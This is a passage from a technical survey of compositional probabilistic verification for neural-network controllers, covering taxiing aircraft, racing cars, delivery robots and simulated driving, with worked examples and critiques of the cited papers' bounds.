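| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 |
| Pooled data throughout | 0.307 | 0.462 |

These are worst cases, in which the remaining 10% of starts are as unfavourable as possible. An aircraft that certainly starts centred and straight fails with probability 0.009 in bright light. Most of the 0.030 comes from the possibility that the aircraft starts near the edge of the taxiway, pointing outwards.

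The last row uses one table for all images, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did. Its failure probability is ten times the correct value for an aircraft that stays in bright light and little more than half the correct value for one that stays in the dark. Pooling the images amounts to assuming that the lighting changes at random from one image to the next, in the proportions of the dataset. Real light usually stays the same for many images, so one aircraft makes few mistakes while another makes them continually.

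Rejecting doubtful images can reduce the risk. Păsăreanu and colleagues used the activity of TaxiNet's neurons to derive rules that identify when its estimate is likely to be wrong. In their model, if an image fails this check, the system takes a new one, and it gives up after a set number of consecutive failures. About 82% of the images passed, heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, and the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway fell.

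### The racing car on a grid

The second case study is a simplified version of the racing car. The car moves over a grid, one cell at a time, and its heading is always a multiple of 45 degrees. A network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from 21 simulated laser readings. The three components are a straight, a left turn and a right turn. The car fails if it leaves the track or does not finish a segment within 30 steps. If it finishes early, it waits for the next segment to begin.

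The table gives the highest failure probability for several sequences of four segments. The car always starts at the beginning of a segment, within two cells of the middle and within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The columns add a requirement that must hold with at least 90% probability.

| Sequence | In the middle and straight | Within one cell of the middle | Two cells to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
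| Four lefts | 0.338 | 0.586 | 0.804 |
| Four rights | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Four straights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, two straights, right | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.203 |
| Right, two straights, left | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

The left and right turns are mirror images, and with perfect estimates the controller could drive any sequence safely from a straight heading, so the difference between them must come from the network's errors. Watson and colleagues suggest that this car might be acceptable on a clockwise circuit but needs more work before it drives an anticlockwise one.

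The last two rows also show an effect of the joins. Both sequences begin with the same three segments, which fail with probability at most 0.060 from a central start, so the final left turn must add at least 0.45. A sequence of four lefts from the same start fails with probability only 0.338. The right turn apparently leaves the car in states from which a left turn is unusually hard, and the two straights do not correct this. Testing left turns only from good starting states would miss the problem.

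### How loose the order-free bound is

For tracks with any mix of segments, Watson and colleagues searched for a shared φ and ε. The bounds for four segments compare as follows with the exact results for particular sequences from a central start:

| Permitted segments | ε | Bound for four segments | Exact results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rights and straights | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.069 for four rights; 0.060 for right, two straights, right |
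| Lefts, rights and straights | 0.74 | over 0.99 | 0.338 for four lefts; 0.514 for right, two straights, left |

The bound for rights and straights is six to seven times higher than the exact results. Some of the difference reflects the bound's broader guarantee, which covers every order of segments and every starting distribution that satisfies φ, while the exact results cover one order and one narrower kind of start. The rest arises because the bound assumes that the survivors at every join have the worst distribution φ allows, and because it uses the same ε for every segment, including straights.

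Requiring one condition φ to suit several components itself raises ε. The search also covered repetitions of a single component, in steps of 0.01, and the lowest usable ε was 0.03 for right turns and 0.14 for left turns. Allowing all three segments in any order raises ε to 0.74, because φ then has to include the states in which a right turn leaves the car, and left turns often fail from those states. With ε = 0.74, the bound allows failure on nearly every track of four segments, so it gives almost no assurance of safety.

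For aircraft that may meet bright and dark scenarios in any order, the lowest ε that Watson and colleagues report is 0.306, which gives a bound of 0.518 on the failure probability over two scenarios. The earlier table gives a higher probability for two dark scenarios, up to 0.551, because it allows a tenth of the aircraft to start in very bad states. This raises the failure probability in a single dark scenario to about 0.35, so these starts do not satisfy φ and the bound does not apply to them. An aircraft that is certain to start centred and straight does satisfy φ, with a failure probability of 0.301.

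Watson and colleagues caution that their models are highly simplified and that the error probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt". They recommend the bound mainly for revealing trends, such as which segments or lighting conditions cause most of the risk.

### Risk over an unlimited length

However small ε is, 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ approaches 1 as k grows, unless ε is exactly zero. The table shows how many components it takes for the bound to exceed one half:

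| ε | Components |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 693 |
| 0.01 | 69 |
| 0.13 | 5 |
| 0.306 | 2 |
| 0.74 | 1 |

A better proof technique would not remove this limit. If the true chance of failure per component never falls below some fixed positive amount, the system will almost certainly fail eventually. In the two-state example, the failure rate settles at about 14.4% of surviving runs per component, whatever the starting distribution. For such a system, a probabilistic bound can support a statement such as "at most 10% of cars fail within ten segments", but not a guarantee of safety on tracks of any length.

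The exception is ε = 0, which Watson and colleagues achieved for straights. Their condition φ, x·b ≤ 0, means that the car has zero probability of being in a state from which it could fail on a straight. Every surviving run also ends in a safe state, so the bound is zero for any number of straights. The condition is permissive enough to include all three kinds of start in the racing car's table.

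When ε = 0, a distribution satisfies φ if all its possible states belong to a certain set, regardless of their exact probabilities. This set serves as an entry region, so the probabilistic rule reduces to the earlier rule for entry regions, applied to a finite model.

A probability of zero in this model may actually be small but positive. Watson and colleagues evaluated the car's network on about 1,000 simulated laser scans for each state and kind of segment. If a particular mistake never occurs in 1,000 scans, its true probability could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of making the mistake at least once in 30 steps would be nearly 9%. Not every mistake leads to a crash, but the guarantee for unlimited straights holds only if the mistakes that never occurred in the scans are impossible or harmless.

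### What the tables leave out

None of the bounds includes a margin for errors in the tables. Păsăreanu and colleagues had already pointed out that such estimates "lack statistical guarantees", and they used the tool FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of failure. FACT could not go beyond four time steps within two hours, while the calculation without intervals covered 30 time steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

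Later methods put an interval around each entry of the table instead. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) guarantee, with a chosen confidence in the data, that the system is safe with at least a calculated probability. They also test whether the intervals still fit a new environment by collecting data there and estimating, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. Their overall score is the median over all states, because states with little data would dominate the minimum. In up to half of the states, the intervals may therefore fit the new environment worse than the score suggests.

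Using a finite set of states causes a separate error, because everything inside one cell shares one row of the table. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied this error with a simulated car that has to brake for an obstacle. Their artificial detector recognised the obstacle with a probability of 62% at 30 metres and 38% at 40 metres, so a single entry for all distances between the two would be wrong almost everywhere. They calculated a confidence interval for each cell, then widened it by an estimate of how much the detection rate varies inside the cell. With this widening, the calculated range for the car's safety contained the true value for every cell size they tried, rather than only for very small cells. The guarantee assumes that the estimated variation is large enough.

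The Markov chain also treats mistakes in successive images as independent once the state and condition are known. If a network misreads 30% of images independently, the probability of five misreadings in a row is 0.24%. But if a shadow causes the misreading and stays in view for five images, the probability could be close to 30%. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) argues for this reason that losing sight of an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error rate. Its error model has separate settings for how often a detector misses an object and how long each gap lasts. The same concern applies to TaxiNet's image check, because a picture taken immediately after a rejected one will probably show the same shadow.

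The environment conditions are idealised too. In the model, light switches instantly between bright and dark, and only after a whole scenario of 20 steps, so the bound does not cover dusk or a cloud that passes after seven steps. Shorter scenarios would allow more frequent changes, but the system would go through more scenarios, and each one would increase the bound. In the car study, the controller always receives the correct segment type, as if from a perfect mode predictor, whereas the component checks for the original racing car included the predictor's mistakes.

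Pasareanu addresses images that do not represent real operating conditions in *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calling the method an "average-case" analysis and arguing that a system should be safe at least in that case. The same talk describes a worst-case analysis that needs no images. It determines which estimates would keep the aircraft safe in each situation, without assuming anything about the network's behavior, and a monitor then stops the system if the network's output falls outside that set. The monitor permits wrong estimates that are harmless, but a less accurate network would trigger it more often.

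## Random outcomes and planners that choose the route

A racing car has to take whatever segment comes next, but a delivery robot in a building can choose its own route. Each room has several doors, the robot has a learned controller for each way of crossing a room, and a *planner* decides at every door which controller to run next. The components now form a map, so the planner can avoid a difficult room. It has to account for how reliable each controller is, because slippery floors, imprecise motors and moving obstacles can make a controller fail.

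### A room with two exits

Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, give an example of a room with two doors and two ways of controlling the robot inside it:

| Controller | Leaves by door 1 | Leaves by door 2 | Gets stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Which controller is better depends on how likely the robot is to reach its goal from each door. The first controller gets the robot out of the room more often, 60% of the time against 40%. But suppose the robot reaches its goal with probability 0.9 from door 1 and 0.2 from door 2. The first controller then succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26, and the second with probability 0.29. If the probability is 0.9 from both doors, the first controller is better, at 0.54 against 0.36. In general, the second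 is better when the robot is more than three times as likely to reach the goal from door 1 as from door 2.

Recording the best probability for each door separately does not work either. Those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, so if the probability of success after either door is 0.9, the predicted success rate would be 0.63, which neither controller achieves. The planner needs the probabilities of all exits together for every controller it could choose, but a scenario summary contains them for only one fixed controller.

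Most work on learned controllers takes a simpler approach, which gives each controller one target door and counts every other outcome as a failure. One probability per controller is then enough for a valid lower bound, although it doesn't count robots that leave by the wrong door and still reach the goal.

### Certificates that fall on average

To get a proven probability for a single controller, an analyst can use a *reach-avoid supermartingale*. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. The reach-avoid version is the counterpart, for systems with random noise, of the Lyapunov barrier certificate, whose value falls at every step. It is a continuous function V of the state that satisfies four conditions for some λ > 1 and ε > 0:

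- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least λ in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the target where V is at most λ, the average value of V after the next step is lower by at least ε.

If such a function exists, the system reaches the target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/λ. A gambler who starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt and plays games that lose money on average has at most a 1/λ chance of ever holding λ euros, since a higher chance would make the average holdings exceed 1 euro. The same reasoning limits the chance that V ever reaches λ. As with the barrier certificate, V cannot keep falling forever, so with probability 1 each run reaches either the target or a value of λ or more.

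Suppose a robot stands at position 1 in a corridor, with its goal at position 0 and an open stairwell at position 3. Each step takes it one position towards the goal with probability 0.8 and one position away with probability 0.2. Let V be 0, 1, 4.5 and 18 at positions 0 to 3. From position 1, the average next value is 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9. From position 2, it is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 18 = 4.4. V falls by 0.1 on average in both cases. Its value at the stairwell gives λ = 18, so the robot falls down the stairs with probability at most 1/18, or 5.6%. The exact probability is 1/21, or 4.8%.

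*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) proves a tighter bound. Suppose V shrinks on average by a factor of γ < 1 at each step, and the system needs at least N steps to get from a starting state to an unsafe one. After N steps, the average of V is at most γᴺ, so the probability of failure is at most γᴺ/λ. The paper takes N = (λ − 1)/(LΔ), rounded down, where L is the steepest slope of V and Δ is the length of the longest step.

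They illustrate the improvement with γ = 0.99, L = 5 and Δ = 0.1, for which N is about 2λ. At λ = 100, the bound on failure drops from 1% to 0.13%. However, these values cannot occur together in the building used for their experiment, which measures only 3 by 3 units. With a slope of at most 5, V needs almost 20 units of distance to rise from 1 to 100. A wall is fewer than ten steps from the start, so with γ = 0.99 the new bound is less than 10% below the old one. The gain is larger where dangers are far away or V shrinks quickly.

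### One certificate for each passage

A certificate for a long task is hard to find, so Žikelić and colleagues divide the task. Their algorithm, CLAPS, starts from a description in SPECTRL, a small language for tasks such as "reach room A, then room B or room C, and never touch a wall". It translates the description into a graph without cycles. Each vertex is a region of states, and each edge is the task of getting from one region to another while avoiding certain states. CLAPS then works through the graph:

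1. It gives the starting region the probability 1 and processes the other regions in an order in which every edge points forward.
2. For each edge into a region, it trains a network to steer the robot and a second network to represent V, in a cycle of training and checking like that of Mandal and colleagues.
3. It repeats the training with different targets to find the highest probability that it can certify for the edge.
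4. It multiplies this probability by the one already stored for the region where the edge begins. If several edges lead into the same region, it keeps the highest product.

The algorithm skips edges that start in regions the robot cannot reach with at least the probability required for the whole task. Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each certificate covers every state in the region where its edge begins, and the noise at each step is independent of what happened before.

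The test environment, Stochastic Nine Rooms, is a square building of three by three rooms. Each room is one unit wide, and the robot moves up to 0.1 units in each direction per step, plus random noise. It has to cross from a small square in the middle of one corner room to a similar square in the opposite corner room. Training a single network for the whole journey failed because the robot occasionally hit a wall and the search for a certificate ran out of time.

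With a limit of four hours per edge, CLAPS certified nine edges with probabilities between 57.7% and 75.1%. It could not certify the simplest route, which passes through the bottom right room. The best certified route has three edges and a probability of 0.723 × 0.615 × 0.745 ≈ 0.33, and Žikelić and colleagues report 33.0%.

A guarantee of 33% would not be enough for a real robot. The controllers are probably much better than that, since none of the plotted runs touched a wall.

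SPECTRL covers only part of *linear temporal logic*, a standard language for statements about what must happen eventually, always or in a certain order. A SPECTRL task must be complete after finitely many steps, so it cannot require a robot to patrol two rooms forever. Žikelić and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) that verifies compositions of trained networks for temporal-logic tasks, but assumes that the system has no random noise and moves according to linear equations. Other researchers have used temporal logic to divide tasks into parts and design rewards for them, without proving how often the combined controller succeeds.

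### When part of the building changes

A local change such as a puddle can invalidate certificates that took hours to compute. *VeRecycle* keeps the certificates unchanged and only lowers the probabilities attached to them. The method does not require information about how the robot's motion has changed in the affected area.

Suppose a certificate V guaranteed the probability ρ before the change, and let m be the lowest value of V anywhere in the changed area. The new guarantee is

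ρ′ = min(ρ, 1 − 1/m), provided that m is at least 1.

The approach treats the changed area as unsafe. The robot reaches a place where V is at least m with probability at most 1/m, so at most that share of runs can fail because of what happens there. If m is less than 1, the certificate guarantees nothing. The paper proves that no higher guaranteed probability would be valid for the same certificate under every possible change in the area.

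In its example, a controller takes a robot from room 4 to room 5 of a nine-room warehouse with a certified probability of 0.88. Water then spills in room 2. The robot does not need to go through room 2, but the guarantee still drops to 0.70, which means V is as low as about 3.3 somewhere in that room. The certificate was valid before the spill despite this low value, because the robot could drift into room 2 and still recover.

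The planned route from room 0 to room 8 runs through room 2, so its guarantee falls to zero. VeRecycle recalculates the probability for every passage and searches for the best remaining route. It gives each passage the length −log ρ′, so that the shortest route has the highest product of probabilities, and applies a standard shortest-path algorithm. The new route goes through rooms 3, 4 and 7 and has a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 0.34.

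The experiments combined nine passages with a change in each of seven rooms. They compared VeRecycle with a conventional method that treated the changed room as unsafe and trained networks to find a new certificate:

| Method | Time per certificate | Average guarantee, one passage | Average guarantee, whole route |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.33 seconds | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Retraining from the old certificate | 192 seconds | 0.62 | 0.42 |
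| New certificate from scratch | 919 seconds | 0.51 | 0.20 |

Starting from scratch gave the lowest guarantees because the search for a certificate often ends before finding the best one. VeRecycle did worst when the change was in one of the two rooms next to the goal, because a change in either room weakened the certificates for both final passages. Its guarantee for the whole route then averaged 0.24, compared with 0.40 for retraining. Its results on other maps will also depend on whether there is a good detour.

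The method requires that the changed area be known exactly and that the robot move as before everywhere else. A puddle that extends one metre further than expected would invalidate the new guarantee.

### Learned rooms on a larger map

The method in *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024) needs only a simulator, whereas the methods above need equations for the robot's motion. It models each room as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which is a Markov chain with a choice of actions in every state. For each exit, a separate controller learns to leave the room safely through that exit.

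A room has too many states for exact analysis, so training also produces a *latent model*, a much smaller MDP that imitates the room. An encoder assigns every real state to a latent state, and the controller bases its action only on the latent state. The same controller can therefore run in both the room and the latent model, and standard algorithms can calculate its success probability in the latent model.

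The planner uses a still smaller model, in which each state records the current room and the room the robot came from. States include the previous room because the best exit can depend on the entrance. For example, if a dangerous spot lies between the left and right doors, a robot that enters on the left may have to leave at the bottom even if the right-hand door is closer to the goal.

Delgrange and colleagues measure the quality of a latent model by its *transition loss* L. This is the average difference between the model's probabilities for the next latent state and the real ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the true and calculated values of a controller differ on average by at most

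γL/(1 − γ),

where γ is a discount factor that makes later successes count for less. They estimate L from simulation, and their guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC): with probability at least 1 − δ, the true L exceeds the estimate by less than ε. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, this takes about 15,000 simulated steps.

The bound is useless at the estimated losses. The four controllers had estimated losses between 0.48 and 0.78, and with γ = 0.99 the formula allows errors of roughly 48 to 77 in values that lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, the loss L would have to be about 0.001. The estimate can be much higher than the true loss because it also counts genuine randomness. If the next state depends on a fair coin toss and the model predicts exactly that, the true loss is 0 but the estimate is 0.5.

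A second theorem covers the whole map. A controller trained in an isolated room starts from positions chosen by the programmer, but on the map its starting positions depend on the previous rooms. The theorem multiplies the losses by a factor that reflects this difference. In the simplest version, the factor is the largest ratio between any starting state's probabilities in the two settings, raised to the power of the number of states. With 100 states, even a ratio of 1.1 would give a factor of about 14,000.

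The experiments used a grid of nine rooms, each 20 × 20 cells, with 11 moving opponents that could pass between rooms. The robot lost a life when it met an opponent or ran out of time. Because the rooms were similar, four controllers, one for each exit direction, were enough instead of 36. A single network trained on the whole grid learned to avoid opponents but not to reach the goal.

Delgrange and colleagues then used the same four controllers on larger maps without retraining them:

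| Map | Lives | Opponents | Observed success | Predicted discounted value | Observed discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 rooms | 1 | 11 | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| 3 × 3 rooms | 3 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| 5 × 5 rooms | 3 | 23 | 49% | 0.176 | 0.008 |
| 5 × 5 rooms | 5 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| 7 × 7 rooms | 7 | 47 | 2.7% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |

The reuse worked on the 5 × 5 map, where the robot reached its goal in about half of the runs, but hardly ever on the 7 × 7 map. The last two columns should agree, but the prediction is about twice the observed value in the first row, 23 to 43 times the observed value in the next three rows, and about 760 times in the last row, though Delgrange and colleagues describe the observed values as "close to the ones predicted by the offline model".

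Timing may explain some of the difference. A success after n steps counts as 0.99ⁿ, so the predicted value of 0.434 corresponds to guaranteed success after 83 steps, and the observed value of 0.010 to guaranteed success after 458 steps. The latent models may therefore have overestimated speed as well as safety. The opponents may also have contributed, because the planner's model assumes that the robot's state on entering a room depends only on the door, which is false when an opponent follows the robot through it.

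### Solving each room once

If every room is already a finite MDP with known probabilities, an algorithm can keep track of all the exits. In *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023) draw each component as a box with entrances and exits, and connect the boxes with wires to form a *string diagram*. Wires can run in both directions, so a robot can go back into a room it has left.

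The calculation is simple when each box has a fixed controller. If the wires run only forwards from A to B, multiplying the matrices of exit probabilities gives the exit probabilities of the combination, as with scenario summaries. If wires also run backwards, the algorithm solves a set of linear equations. The exit probabilities are needed even when the question is only about rewards, such as deliveries completed, because the reward collected in B depends on which entrance the robot uses.

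Nobody knows in advance which controller is best for a box, so the 2023 algorithm tries every fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. It discards results that are no better than another at any exit. With two actions in each of 100 states, there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, or about 10³⁰.

The method works well when small boxes occur many times. On a laptop, it took 21 seconds to analyse a 100-million-state model of a patrol through rooms, floors and buildings. When the researchers hid some of the repetition, so that the program had to solve more boxes separately, the time rose to 42 and then 83 seconds. Another model represents sending data packets in batches. With this model split into the smallest possible boxes, the analysis exceeded the 20-minute limit. Solving each batch as one box took 1 to 3 seconds, while the standard tool PRISM needed about a minute for the whole model.

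The later work by Watanabe and colleagues keeps only controllers that are optimal for some trade-off between the exits, so it doesn't have to try every rule. The exit probabilities of these controllers form the *Pareto curve*, on which no exit can become more likely without another becoming less likely. In the room with two doors, the curve is a straight line from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.1), and the points in between come from choosing at random between the controllers at its two ends.

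To find the curve, the algorithm gives each exit a weight and looks for the controller with the highest weighted sum of exit probabilities. With equal weights of one half, the best sum in this room is 0.3, so no controller can have a total probability above 0.6 of leaving by the two exits. Each search yields one point that a controller can achieve and one line that no controller can cross. The algorithm continues until the points and lines are close together, then replaces the room with a small MDP that has one action for each corner of the curve. After that, the room's size no longer matters, but its number of exits does, because a room with three exits needs a surface in three dimensions.

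The result is a lower and an upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal. Loops can greatly widen the gap between these bounds. Suppose that on each attempt a robot returns to its starting point with probability 0.99 and reaches the goal with a probability somewhere between 0.001 and 0.009. If it tries again after every return, its overall success probability is between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. An uncertainty of 0.008 in one room therefore becomes 0.8 overall. But even a large error has no effect if it is in a room that the best route never enters.

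Neither of these papers uses neural networks, but learned controllers could serve as the actions of the tiny MDPs. A robot with three trained controllers for a room would have three actions on entering it, each with its own exit probabilities. Lower bounds on these probabilities are enough to give a valid lower bound for the whole map. Reach-avoid supermartingales could provide them, with one certificate for each exit that treats the other exits as unsafe. Each bound would have to hold for every state in which the robot might pass through the door, because a string diagram represents a door as a single state. If the probabilities came from simulation instead, their errors could grow in loops, as in the example.

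### New layouts

Of these methods, only string diagrams give a useful guarantee for a new layout without new training or certificates. An analyst can rearrange the boxes and the program recombines the stored results, though each answer applies to only one diagram. Delgrange and colleagues also reuse their controllers on new maps, but their PAC bound is too weak to show how well the controllers will perform there.

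CLAPS and VeRecycle each certify one given building. Each CLAPS certificate is specific to walls at particular coordinates. VeRecycle allows for an unknown change in one area and can choose a new route, but only through passages that already have certificates. The temporal-logic compositions have the same limit because they start from a known system and a fixed task.

The theory of supermartingales can apply to more than one building. Suppose a catalogue contains a few kinds of room, and each kind has, for every pair of doors, a controller certified to succeed with probability at least p from anywhere in the doorway. If every exit region fits inside the next entry region, the robot can follow any route through k rooms, on any map built from the catalogue, with probability at least pᵏ. This is the previous section's bound for unknown sequences with p = 1 − ε, except that the planner may choose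 the route while the robot is moving.

Such a catalogue would need much stronger certificates than the ones in the Nine Rooms experiments. Guaranteeing 90% over ten rooms would require a p of about 98.95%, or a λ of about 95 in the simple bound. The best passage that CLAPS certified, at 75.1%, corresponds to a λ of about 4.

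## Estimating unseen environments from simulations of their components

*Statistical model checking* estimates the probability that a system meets a specification from a finite number of simulated runs. It treats the controller as a *black box*, so the analyst observes the car's behaviour and needs no access to the neural network inside.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an analyst wants an estimate that lies within ε of the true probability, with a chance of at most δ of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, k independent runs are enough if

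k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A margin of 0.01 with 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) requires 18,445 runs. A margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many. The required number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of possible states, so the method works equally well for small and large controllers.

The stated confidence is only correct if the analyst uses a valid statistical method. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) found that many tools use methods whose results are wrong more often than the stated confidence allows. One common example is the textbook confidence interval based on the normal distribution. If a car passes all 50 runs, this interval has zero width and gives a success probability of exactly 100%, but a car that fails 2% of the time still has a 36% chance of passing all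 50.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is calculated directly from the binomial distribution. For 50 successes in 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval is 92.9% to 100%. They also warn against checking the interval after every run and stopping once it is narrow enough, because its width depends on the results so far and this rule tends to stop when those results are misleading.

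The main drawback of simulating whole environments is that each new one needs its own runs. Four kinds of component form 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences of length five, and estimating each to within 0.01 would take nearly 19 million long simulations, most of which would repeat the same straights and junctions.

### Passing end states to the next component

*Compositional Simulation-Based Analysis of AI-Based Autonomous Systems for Markovian Specifications* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) reduces this repetition by simulating the components in order. In its example, one car follows another to an intersection, where the leader turns left, turns right or goes straight with equal probability. The specification requires the cars to stay 5 to 15 metres apart.

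The method first simulates the approach to the intersection and stores the positions and headings in which the two cars arrive. It then simulates the three continuations from these stored states. The cars kept the correct distance in all runs of the approach, and in 91%, 90% and 88% of the runs that went left, straight on and right. Averaging over the three directions and multiplying by the result for the approach gives an estimate of 0.90 for the whole drive. Simulating each whole drive from the beginning gave 0.88 and took about four times as many simulator steps.

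These estimates have wide margins of error. The right turn, for example, had only 50 runs, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 19 percentage points. Yalcinkaya and colleagues stopped simulating a component once the standard error of the cars' average end state had settled. This rule does not limit the error in the estimated probability of success.

The method also has two structural limits. The runs at the intersection start from the end states of one approach, so a different approach requires new runs. Multiplication also works only for a *memoryless* specification, which an observer can check at each moment without knowing what happened before. The distance rule is memoryless, but a rule that allows at most one near-stop per journey is not, because a near-stop at the intersection breaks the rule only if there was one earlier. *Towards Fully-Compositional Simulation-Based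 Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yalcinkaya, Fremont and Seshia, 2024) named specifications with memory as the next step.

### Following the specification across a join

Pomalapally and colleagues remove both limits. They simulate each component separately, from its own range of starting states, and store the runs. To handle memory, they express the specification as an *automaton*, a small state machine that processes a run step by step and tracks the earlier events that matter to the rule. For the near-stop rule, the automaton has three states: no near-stop so far, one near-stop, and rule broken.

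Suppose that 80% of cars finish a straight without a near-stop and 20% finish it with one. At the following junction, 70% of cars make no near-stop, 20% make one and 10% make more. A car that arrives without a near-stop obeys the rule with probability 0.9, and a car that has already made one obeys it with probability 0.7. The probability for the whole road is therefore

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86.

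Checking the two components separately and multiplying the results would give 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, which leaves out the effect of the stops on the straight. The correct calculation needs no extra simulations, because a program can read each stored run of the junction twice, once with the automaton starting in "no near-stop" and once in "one near-stop".

### Reweighting the stored runs

The example assumed that cars arrive at the junction in the same physical state as in the stored runs, which is not generally true. Suppose cars pass a junction 99% of the time when they enter it slowly and 80% of the time when they enter it fast. If the 1,000 stored runs contain 500 of each, 495 + 400 = 895 succeed, and the score is 0.895. This score is too high for an environment where a long straight comes before the junction and 90% of cars arrive fast.

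*Importance sampling* corrects it by giving each run a weight, equal to how likely its starting state is after the preceding component divided by how likely it was in the stored runs. A slow run gets the weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and a fast run gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The corrected estimate is

(495 × 0.2 + 400 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.819.

This is the correct value, 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.80, and it required no new simulation of the junction.

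The full estimator combines the weights with the automaton. Let μ(q) be the estimated probability that the automaton is in state q when the car leaves the first component. Let N be the number of stored runs of the second component, all of which the program evaluates from q, and let sᵢ be the starting state of run i. The probability that the automaton ends in state q′ is then

μ′(q′) = Σ over q of μ(q) · (1/N) · Σ over runs i that lead from q to q′ of o(sᵢ | q) / ι(sᵢ).

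Here ι is the density of starting states in the stored runs, and o( · | q) is the density of states in which cars leave the first component with the automaton in state q. Each q needs its own density because a car's history affects its condition. For example, a car that has just nearly stopped probably enters the next component slowly.

The formula printed by Pomalapally and colleagues appears to divide by the number of runs that lead from q to q′ instead of by N. This must be a slip, because with all weights equal to 1, the formula would assign a probability of 1 to every end state that occurs, even if there are several.

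Pomalapally and colleagues compute the densities with *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell-shaped bump on every recorded state and adds up the bumps. For longer roads, they repeat the calculation at each join. If a Scenic program chooses a component at random, they average the results for the alternatives, and if it shuffles components, they average over all the orders.

### The experiments in MetaDrive

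Pomalapally and colleagues tested the method on the driving simulator MetaDrive's built-in expert policy, a neural controller for general driving. They simulated 1,000 runs each of a straight, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. From these 4,000 runs, they estimated results for all 28 combinations of seven composite roads and four specifications. For comparison, they simulated each composite road 1,000 times from start to finish.

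Two of the specifications are safety rules. *2-Stop* forbids more than one near-stop, and *Tollgate* forbids staying below a low speed for more than three steps in a row. The other two require something to happen eventually. *V-Shaped* requires the car to go fast, then slowly, then fast again, and *Sustained* requires a large steering angle for three steps in a row. Nobody had trained the policy to satisfy any of the four, so low scores are not evidence of bad driving.

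The results for Tollgate were as follows:

| Road | Whole-road runs | Estimate from components | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, intersection | 0.675 | 0.707 | +0.032 |
| Straight, intersection, straight | 0.652 | 0.690 | +0.038 |
| Straight, roundabout, curve | 0.431 | 0.474 | +0.043 |
| Curve, straight, intersection, straight | 0.567 | 0.621 | +0.054 |
| Curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 0.382 | 0.382 | 0.000 |
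| Straight, then one of curve, intersection, roundabout | 0.980 | 0.958 | −0.022 |
| Straight, then all three in random order | 0.915 | 0.894 | −0.021 |

The last two rows cannot describe the same intersections as the first row. If a third of the roads continued with an intersection and cars obeyed the rule on only 67.5% of those, the overall figure would be at most 89.2%, even with perfect results on the other two thirds, but it was 98% in the whole-road runs. The simulations for the last two rows probably used different road geometry or settings, so these rows can be compared with each other but not with the rows above.

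Over all 28 combinations, the estimates differed from the whole-road runs by 0.039 on average. In eight cases the difference was more than 0.05, which is over three times the standard error of a 1,000-run result. For the two safety rules on the five fixed sequences, the component method gave a higher probability than the whole-road runs in nine of ten cases. These cases are not independent because they share stored runs, but the pattern suggests that the method slightly overestimates safety on such roads.

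The largest error was 0.116, for the Sustained rule on the shuffled road, where the component method gave 0.426 and the whole-road runs gave 0.310. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute this error to the starting states. On a complete road, the car starts each component in the state in which it left the previous one, whereas the starting states of the stored runs come from a separate distribution. Reweighting can correct for this difference only where the two distributions overlap. They varied the shape of each component and the car's initial speed and heading to increase the overlap.

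### Where the time savings come from

In a second experiment, each method had 15 minutes to generate runs. On one four-component road, this was enough for 753 complete drives or 14,871 single-component runs. Pomalapally and colleagues compared each result with the same method's earlier result from 1,000 runs. The average deviation was 0.029 for the component method and 0.039 for whole-road simulation. These deviations measure how quickly each method settles, but not its accuracy, since a method that settled quickly on a wrong value would also have a low deviation.

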